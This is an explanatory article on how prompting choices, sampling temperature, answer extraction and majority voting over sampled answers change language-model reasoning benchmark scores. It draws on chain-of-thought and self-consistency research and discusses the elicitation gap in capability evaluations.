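# How Prompt Hints and Majority Voting over Sampled Answers Change Reasoning Scores, and What This Means for Capability Evaluations

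## How a reasoning score is produced

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions and a way to mark the answers. Reasoning benchmarks contain questions that take several steps to solve. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems in school arithmetic, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 questions a year, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right, and developers, buyers and governments treat it as a measure of what the model can do.

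A model whose weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same can score very differently on the same questions depending on how someone prompts it, how many answers they sample and how they pick one answer from the samples. A published score may therefore be well below what the same model scores under other conditions. The question is when a standard score understates a model's ability, by how much, and for whom the difference matters.

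### From a question to a percentage

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The evaluator decides everything else that goes into a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls these choices the "evaluation protocol": which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. No protocol is standard, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST, the US standards agency, opened its own draft guidance to comment in January 2026.

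The evaluator first puts the question in a prompt, which may also include an instruction, a required answer format and a few example questions with their solutions. The mathematics prompt in *Router Prior Bias* (2026), for instance, includes an instruction to reason step by step and then put the final answer in a box. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. A prompt hint is any text the evaluator adds to help the model, from an instruction on how to work to a part of the answer. Small changes to the prompt can change the score a lot. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Results from one model and five orders are weak evidence of the effect's typical size, but the lowest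 score came from the examples' original order in the source, which an evaluator would use by default.

Next comes the choice of how to generate text. At each step the model assigns a raw score $z_i$ to every possible next token, and the software turns these into probabilities:

$$p_i \propto \exp(z_i / T)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and in the limit of zero the software always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Above zero the software draws tokens at random, so each run gives a different chain of thought and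 sometimes a different answer. The model therefore has some probability of getting each question right.

Researchers use different settings. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers of open-weight reasoning models had used for the 2024 AIME questions. (A reasoning model has learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought without being asked, though the list also includes models that learned from other models' worked solutions.) Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from about 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of repeats from 1 to 64. In the paper's tests of nine models, varying only the temperature changed scores by up to 15 percentage points. Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature, since OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only a temperature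 of 1, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026).

The evaluator also caps the length of the output. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different caps, and accuracy rose from 0.08% at 8 tokens to 93.18% at 1,024. A 256-token cap is more worrying than an 8-token one because its score, 51.55%, looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model, even though the cap cut off 59.2% of the answers. With the model's thinking mode on, the same cap gave 8.4%, because the reasoning used up all the tokens before any answer appeared. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 did not improve accuracy.

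A program then has to find the answer in the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after the words "The answer is". *Router Prior Bias* uses the last boxed expression. If there isn't one, it uses a number after a marker of four hash signs, and if that is also missing, the last number in the response. To see how much such rules matter, Verma scored the same GSM8K outputs in three ways. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, and requiring the four-hash marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

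Scoring the extracted answer requires a checker that tells right answers from wrong ones. For mathematics this is usually an answer key, for code a set of unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output), and for open-ended questions often a second language model acting as judge. On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can instead skip the written answer and read off which option letter the model assigns the highest probability. This works only if the evaluator reads the probabilities at a point where the model is about to write the letter. In Verma's runs of Qwen3-14B on MMLU, three workable set-ups scored between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth looked for the letter at the first position after a chat-style prompt, where the model was not reliably about to write one, and scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

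The last step is to average results over questions and repeated runs. On a 30-question test such as AIME, one question is worth 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Inspect's *Scoring Metrics*, the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives the mean over repeats as the default, whereas lm-evaluation-harness, another common tool, keeps only the first repeat. Both defaults estimate the same quantity, but the second is noisier. Inspect also offers three metrics that measure different quantities from these defaults: the maximum over repeats, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and the chance that all k are right.

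### One answer, a vote, or any of k

Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the average chance that one sampled answer is right. Most people have this measure in mind when they read a benchmark score.

Self-consistency, or majority voting, is the method that Wang and colleagues introduced. The evaluator samples k chains of thought for one question, throws the reasoning away and returns the most frequent final answer. In symbols, if the sampled answers are $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the method returns

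$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

which just counts the votes for each candidate $a$ and takes the largest count. The resulting accuracy is maj@k. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question, mostly at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and averaged the result over ten runs. Greedy decoding would be useless here, since it would give 40 copies of more or less the same answer.

The third measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a question on each independent attempt, then

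$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

for that question, and the benchmark score is the average over questions. In practice nobody knows $p$. Estimating it from a few samples and putting the estimate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a corrected version. They draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

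$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer.

A small example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose a test has ten questions. The model has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly on each try for six of them and a 0.3 chance for the other four, and whenever it gets a given question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer.

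Single-sample accuracy is $(6 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.3)/10$, or 48%.

With a vote over very many samples, the right answer gets about 60% of the votes on each of the six easier questions and wins. On the four harder ones, the wrong answer wins with about 70%. So maj@k approaches 60% as the number of samples grows, but it first drops slightly and then rises slowly. With three samples per question the vote scores 47.5%, slightly worse than a single answer, and with 33 it scores about 53%. This assumes that all wrong answers to a question are the same. If they were scattered over many values, 30% of the votes could be enough for the right answer to win on the harder questions.

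The chance of failing all 32 attempts at one of the harder questions is $0.7^{32}$, or about 1 in 90,000. The chance is far smaller for the easier questions, so the pass@32 score is almost exactly 100%.

Which of the model's three scores matters, 48%, 60% or 100%, depends on who is using it. A person who asks once and acts on the reply should expect to be right 48% of the time. The 60% applies to someone who can draw many samples but cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. The 100% is the pass@32 score, and it applies to someone with a checker, such as a programmer whose unit tests will reject every bad attempt. Without a checker, that person would have 32 answers to each question and no way to know which to use. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle, which knows the tests in advance, pick the best sample. The measure is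 much less meaningful on multiple-choice questions, since blind guessing among four options gives a pass@32 of 99.99%.

The best sampling temperature also depends on the measure. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when any success is enough but hurts when only one attempt counts. An evaluator who tunes the settings for one measure and then reports the other will get a score that is too low.

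### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out a model's best possible performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting the model to plan or break up a task, giving it tools such as a command line, generating several responses and choosing the best, using software to guide it through repeated rounds of work, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. The elicitation gap is the difference between a reported score and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation at a stated budget. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, used the term in its 2024 guidance on estimating capabilities.

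The budget must be stated because the gap depends on the resources available. If the reported score in the ten-question example is 48%, the gap is 12 points for someone who can draw many samples but has no checker, and 52 points for someone who also has a checker. It is zero for someone who will ask only once and has no better prompt. Real models show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a 2021 model trained for programming, on HumanEval. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when they kept the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, and 77.5% when they kept one that passed the unit tests. With the same sampling budget, the gap was therefore about 7 points without the tests and 40 points with them. A budget can also take other forms, such as a limit on how much text an agent may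 read and write during a task.

A reasoning score should be reported with the help the model received, for the same reason it should be reported with the budget. A hint that tells the model to work step by step adds no information about the particular question. A hint that contains part of the solution also raises the score, but the result then reflects the model together with whoever wrote the hint. That result is useful for assessing what an expert could do with the model, but misleading for assessing what a novice could do.

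Many published results omit even basic facts about how the model was tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, so readers of most of these papers cannot estimate the size of the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that omits how the model was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration, which seems right.

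Some causes of low scores, such as the 8-token cap and the loose extraction rule, are closer to bugs than to elicitation problems, and an evaluator who reads a few outputs will catch them. The distinction isn't always clear, because a 256-token cap could be a bug in one study and a deliberate budget in another. Elicitation can also make a score too high. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the test questions and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another, and counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

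On a leaderboard, an underestimate often does limited damage. If a protocol lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same, and at worst a customer picks a slightly inferior product. An underestimate can do more harm in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The evaluator compares the score with a threshold, and a score below it can lead a developer to release the model with weaker safeguards. Outsiders then have months to do the elicitation that the evaluator skipped, and an attacker who can recognise a success may need only one among many attempts. An overestimate also does harm, mainly through delay and needless restrictions, but a developer can usually reverse those, while nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. How large an underestimate is dangerous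 depends on the attacker. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford, so the same model may fall below the threshold for one user and above it for another.

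## 2020 to 2022: prompts that made models reason step by step

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and a user could give it a new task by describing the task in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Larger versions of the model often gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

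Outsiders who tried the model that summer found much bigger differences between prompts. The essayist Gwern wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The line was circulating by 18 July 2020, when a commenter quoted it in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the forum MetaFilter. A blog post from the same month, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), also argued that when GPT-3 fails at a task, we learn only that the prompt didn't work.

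Gwern supported this with examples. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's prompt had produced a score below chance, and a better prompt raised it above 70%. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, had collected questions that GPT-3 got wrong through AI Dungeon, a text game that ran a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

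The underlying argument is that a right answer that guessing can't explain shows the model is able to give it, while a wrong answer could come from a missing ability, an ambiguous prompt or an unlucky sample. Taken strictly, this would make inability impossible to prove, since nobody can try every prompt. But in practice, Gwern considered that a model might really lack an ability only after ruling out a handful of common causes of failure, such as a bad prompt or noisy sampling. When he tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones), he found that the model assigned almost exactly equal probabilities to 0 and 1, however many examples he added. That is much better evidence of inability than a wrong answer to one prompt.

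### Worked examples with the steps written out

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., January 2022) added worked steps between the question and the answer in each example of a few-shot prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard version gives only the answer, 11, while the new one first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given such examples, a large enough model writes out steps for the next question too.

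They wrote eight examples by hand, without tuning them, and used the same eight on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. Decoding was greedy, and no model received any extra training. The baseline was a few-shot prompt with the answers only. These are the GSM8K scores for three families of models, LaMDA and PaLM from Google and the instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 (whose sizes are Wei and colleagues' presumption):

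| Model | Parameters | Answers only (%) | Written steps (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
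| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Every model under 10 billion parameters did worse on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps. The losses were only a point or two, but these models solved very few problems even without the steps, so some lost more than half their score. Wei and colleagues read the outputs and found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Some also repeated themselves and never reached an answer that a program could extract, so part of the loss came from unfinished answers rather than faulty reasoning.

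Wei and colleagues say that the gains appear only at around 100 billion parameters. Their table doesn't quite support this, because PaLM 62B tripled its score and PaLM 8B gained a few points on some of the easier arithmetic sets. The threshold seems to vary with the model family and the difficulty of the questions.

Difficulty matters for large models as well. Written steps raised the largest GPT-3's score from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, a set of problems that need several steps. They lowered its score from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step word problems, and from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. So the method helps most where a question needs several steps and the model scores poorly with the standard prompt.

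Scores varied with who wrote the examples in the prompt. When three people separately wrote steps for the same eight questions, LaMDA 137B scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, all at least double the baseline. The choice of writer made a larger difference on a toy task about whether a coin is still heads up, changing the score from 99.6% to 71.4%. In a preliminary experiment with reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they could reasonably have reported that the model couldn't do it. Wei and colleagues conclude that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and their measurements support the same point Gwern had made earlier.

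### Five words instead of eight examples

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. To get a numerical answer, they ran the model a second time on the question, its reasoning and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

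The main model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. Adding the instruction raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith. With eight examples in the prompt, it scored 15.6% and 33.8% when the examples showed only answers, and 48.7% and 93.0% when they included written steps. The instruction alone produced about four-fifths of the gain from eight examples with written steps. PaLM 540B gained a similar amount on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

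Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 wordings on MultiArith. All nine that encouraged reasoning beat the baseline of 17.7%, but their scores varied widely. "First," scored 77.3%, "Let's think" 57.5% and "The answer is after the proof." 45.7%. Irrelevant sentences did not help ("It's a beautiful day." scored 13.1%), and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as the baseline. The gain thus depends on getting the model to write out its reasoning, not just on adding text to the prompt. But an evaluator who happened to pick "The answer is after the proof." instead of "First," would have scored the same model more than 30 points lower.

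The gain from the instruction also depended on the model's size and training. The original GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters went from 3.3% to 19.0% on MultiArith with the instruction. The instruction-trained text-davinci-001, probably of the same size, went from 8.0% to 47.8%, and its successor text-davinci-002 gained 61 points. No GPT-3 version below the largest size gained as much as one point. The model size at which a hint starts to help also depends on the kind of hint. PaLM 62B gained only 3.5 points on GSM8K from the instruction alone, compared with 20 from the worked examples of Wei and colleagues.

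Some of the gains came from the prompt's closing phrase rather than from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the instruction seemed to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.7% to 54.8%. The lower score is far below the 50% or so expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often wasn't answering yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues switched to the plainer closing phrase "The answer is", the baseline scored 54.3% and the step-by-step version 52.3%, so the whole gain had come from a phrase that didn't suit the baseline. The same switch made almost no difference on GSM8K, so the arithmetic results stand.

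### Why writing the steps helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. If the model has to give its answer first, it must do all the work in one pass through those layers. Gwern wrote in 2020 that a problem may need too many successive steps for a single pass, even if the model can do each step separately. Users had already found that GPT-3 would solve some arithmetic problems when they rewrote the problems as a dialogue that worked through the steps.

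Writing changes this because every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. With $L$ layers and $m$ tokens written before the answer, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from $L$ to about

$$L \times (m + 1)$$

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so writing 50 tokens of working before the answer lets it run about 4,900 layers in sequence instead of 96. The written working also stores intermediate results. One question in Wei and colleagues' paper is how many keystrokes are needed to type the numbers from 1 to 500. There are 9 one-digit numbers, 90 with two digits and 401 with three, so the total is 9 + 2 × 90 + 3 × 401 = 1,392. A model that answers at once must find all three counts, multiply and add before it writes the first digit. If it writes the counts down first, it can look them up when it needs them.

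Wei and colleagues tested this account by varying the examples in the prompt. LaMDA 137B scored 6.5% on GSM8K when the examples gave only answers and 14.3% when they gave written steps before the answer. It scored 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the steps and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. PaLM 540B showed the same pattern.

The dots give the model more passes, but they don't depend on what it has worked out so far, so they carry no results forward. Extra computation alone was therefore not enough, at least for a model with no training in using the dots. The other variant puts the reasoning after the answer to test whether worked solutions merely remind the model of relevant knowledge. The prompt still contains that reminder, but the gain disappears, so the steps have to come before the answer for the model to use them.

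An equation alone was not enough for GSM8K either (5.4%), though it helped on simpler datasets. GSM8K problems are wordy, and much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation.

When the answer was right, the steps were usually sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from LaMDA 137B and found that only one or two were right by luck. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% came from nearly correct reasoning with a small slip. Adding an external calculator raised PaLM 540B's score only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so arithmetic slips explain few of that model's remaining errors. Extra steps can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one of Kojima and colleagues' examples, 15 people go to a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and the 8 children eat free. The model correctly worked out that the 7 adults would pay $35, then added the 8 children to get $43.

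### Four kinds of hint

These prompts all raise scores, but they don't all tell us the same thing about the model. It helps to sort hints by what they contain:

- instructions on how to work, such as "Let's think step by step";
- worked examples, which show other questions with their solutions;
- facts about the task, such as a formula or the meaning of a term;
- part of the answer, such as an intermediate result or a list of options to rule out.

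An instruction mostly reveals existing ability, since it adds no information about the particular question. If the score goes from 10% to 41%, the knowledge behind the extra correct answers must have been in the model already. Giving the model part of an answer does add information about the question. If the evaluator rules out two of four options, a model that guesses at random goes from 25% to 50%, and the whole gain comes from the evaluator.

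A hint that states a fact can remind a model of something it knows or supply something it lacks, depending on the model. Another of Wei and colleagues' questions asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from a wire 4 feet long. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and got 8. Suppose the smaller model succeeds after an evaluator tells it that a foot is 12 inches. If it can also state the conversion when asked separately, the hint only prompted it to use what it knew; otherwise, the hint supplied missing knowledge. Telling it that the wire is 48 inches long would do the hard step for it and leave one division. Evaluators can use this kind of hint to see how far a model is from finishing alone, so some safety tests now give such hints in measured amounts.

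Worked examples can teach a model a procedure, so it is harder to tell with them than with instructions whether the prompt reveals an ability or supplies it. The clearest borderline case is a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples spell out the complete method, and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. They raised LaMDA 137B's score from 5.8% to 77.5%.

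The score seems to reflect both the prompt and the model's own ability. The prompt supplied the method, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model would have found it alone. But smaller models given the same examples mostly failed, so carrying out the method takes an ability that the prompt doesn't provide. PaLM 540B also applied the method to names longer than any in the examples, scoring 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four. Kojima and colleagues' bare instruction, which contains no method, raised text-davinci-002's score on a four-word version from 0.2% to 57.6%. That is a different model, but the result suggests that a large model could often find the method without being shown it.

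### Examples with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what examples contribute by giving models 16 solved examples and replacing the correct labels with random ones. They used six models, each with two scoring methods, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores generally fell by no more than 5 points and mostly stayed well above the scores without examples. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores more, typically by 3 to 16 points. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of input to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

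In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported a similar result for newer base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. In their version of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B had to judge whether a proposed solution was true or false, so guessing gives 50%. Four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to roughly 61%. Sixteen examples with correct labels raised it to about 68%. More than half of the total gain therefore came from examples whose labels carried no information. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, examples with random labels raised the accuracy of the larger Llama 3.1 70B by about 13 points.

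Shrivastava and colleagues have evidence that what the model learned from the correct labels explains at most part of the remaining 7 points on GSM8K. They had the model label the examples itself, put those labels into a new prompt and repeated the process. After two rounds, its GSM8K accuracy had improved noticeably without any correct labels from outside.

Random labels don't always help. On a fourth dataset, Gender, the 70B model did significantly worse with randomly labeled examples than with none, but one round of its own labels worked as well as correct labels. The model already scored about 75% without examples, so it probably had little to learn about the format and could do worse if the labels were bad.

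These tasks all have short, fixed answers, and the result doesn't fully carry over to written reasoning. The content of the examples matters much more when the model has to produce a chain of thought. When Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, it scored 27.0% with worked examples from CommonsenseQA and 88.2% with arithmetic examples. In 2020, Brown and colleagues had left open whether examples teach a model a new task or prompt it to use one it has already learned. The answer appears to depend on the task, with examples closer to prompting a learned task in classification and closer to teaching a new one in the last-letter puzzle.

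### Changes of format that carry no information

Even a prompt with the right content can score badly because of its formatting. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that an earlier team's prompts ended in a space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so a prompt that already ends in one tends to make them produce a number. Removing the space raised scores slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labelled examples.

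In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured such effects systematically on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the wording and solved examples fixed and varied only the capitalization, spacing, punctuation and numbering style, so that "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:" or option (A) might become [A]. For each task they sampled ten plausible formats and recorded the spread, the best accuracy minus the worst.

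The median spread in scores across the ten formats was 7.5 points. The largest, 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, was an extreme case. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not remove the differences between formats. The true spreads are probably wider, because ten formats are a small sample of the possible ones.

No format was best for every model, so comparisons between models are unreliable too. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in a different format. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A significance test on 1,000 questions accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of format.

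The tasks had short answers and the models date from 2022 and 2023, so the 7.5-point figure may not hold for every reasoning benchmark. But a score from one prompt doesn't show how much the score would vary with other prompts. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range. The upper end is more informative about what a model can do, provided that the evaluator chooses the format using questions that don't count toward the score. Finding the range can be inexpensive. With GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for less than $10 per task on average and found a median spread of 6.4 points.

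## 2022 to 2023: sampling many answers and taking a vote

Wei and colleagues changed the prompt but still took one greedy answer to each question. Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues kept those prompts but sampled 40 answers to each question and chose the final answer by majority vote. This raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training or new information in the prompt.

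An example from Wang and colleagues shows the kind of mistake a vote can correct. Henry stops twice on a 60-mile ride, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the question asks how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. The researchers hypothesized that correct chains, even when they take different routes, tend to agree on the final answer more than faulty chains do.

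### The algorithm

Self-consistency samples k chains of thought and returns the most frequent final answer. A model can reach the same answer $a$ to a question $q$ through many different chains $r$. The total probability of the answer is the sum over all of them, and the share of votes for $a$ is an estimate of that sum:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a) \;\approx\; P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

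The vote picks the answer with the largest estimate. Greedy decoding follows just one chain, and its answer can have a smaller total probability than an answer that many less likely chains share. This is probably what happened with Henry's 40 miles.

Wang and colleagues tested LaMDA, PaLM, two versions of GPT-3 and UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. For every model except GPT-3, they sampled each token from the 40 most likely, which rules out very odd continuations. On the arithmetic tests, the standard deviation over the ten runs was at most half a point, so luck in sampling doesn't explain the gains.

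The method needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Counting identical outputs would be useless for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem will rarely match word for word.

Papers usually report the gain from voting relative to greedy decoding, which tends to score higher than a single random sample. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports both baselines for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 26.5% with greedy decoding, 21.8% with one sample at a temperature of 0.6, and 42.0% with a vote. Voting therefore scored 15.5 points higher than greedy decoding and 20.2 points higher than a single sample.

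### Why the votes count equally

The model assigns each chain a probability, so Wang and colleagues tried weighting the votes by probability instead of counting them equally. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 74.4% with equal votes, 74.1% with votes weighted by normalised probability and 59.9% with votes weighted by raw probability.

The raw probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a chain of 60 tokens has about a ninth of the weight of a chain of 50. A few short or unusually predictable chains can dominate the weighted vote, and the result is not much better than the greedy score of 56.5%.

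Normalising removes the effect of length by taking the geometric mean of the $K$ token probabilities:

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log P(t_j \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})\right)$$

In the example, both chains now have a weight of 0.8. Wang and colleagues found that the real weights were nearly equal too, so the weighted count was close to an ordinary count, and the model's probabilities did little to separate right solutions from wrong ones. Nearly all the useful information was in how often an answer came up. When they divided each answer's total weight by its number of votes, which leaves only the average weight, the score fell to 22.1%.

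Minerva gave a similar result. Choosing the sample with the highest log-likelihood scored 23.8% on MATH, 2 points above a random sample and far below the vote. Later weighting schemes have not done much better. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares seven confidence-weighted methods with the plain vote on eight models and five benchmarks. After correcting for multiple comparisons, no method was significantly better than the vote for any pairing of model and benchmark.

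On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so a narrow win is a reason to doubt the answer. A wide win is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because a model that misreads a question the same way every time will also produce matching answers.

### When a vote helps

The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each juror independently has a chance $p$ of being right. For an odd number of jurors $k$, the chance that the majority is right is

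$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the chance that the majority answer is correct is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 0.68, with five votes and about 0.90 with 41. It approaches 1 as votes are added. But if $p$ is 0.4, the same formula gives about 0.32 for five votes and 0.10 for 41, so taking 41 votes instead of a single answer lowers the chance of being right from 40% to about 10%.

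The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that real jurors aren't independent, because they hear the same witnesses and share many assumptions. Samples from a language model are independent in the narrow sense that the software draws each chain separately once the weights, prompt and question are fixed. But everything that could mislead the model is common to all the samples. If a question's wording usually leads the model to the wrong method, drawing more samples will only measure that tendency more precisely.

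According to the encyclopedia, as a jury with common evidence grows, its majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it is neutral. For a benchmark, the equivalent limit is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote converges on that answer, at a speed that depends on its lead over the second most probable answer.

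With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to this case. If voters choose the right option with probability 0.4 and three wrong ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the right option is the outright winner 51% of the time with 11 voters, 77% with 51 and 98% with 301. Arithmetic problems have many possible wrong answers, which helps even more. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a lower bound on the chance that the right answer, with probability $p_1$, wins a vote of $N$ samples:

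$$1 - \sum_{j \geq 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_j})^2}$$

The sum runs over the wrong answers, and the bound applies when each of them is less likely than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 14 wrong answers, at 5% each. The bound shows that a vote over 40 answers will be right at least 79% of the time, and a vote over 64 at least 98%. If one wrong answer had a probability of 35% instead, a vote over enough answers would almost always be wrong. The single-sample accuracy is 30% in both cases, so an evaluator also needs to know how the model's errors are distributed to tell whether voting will help.

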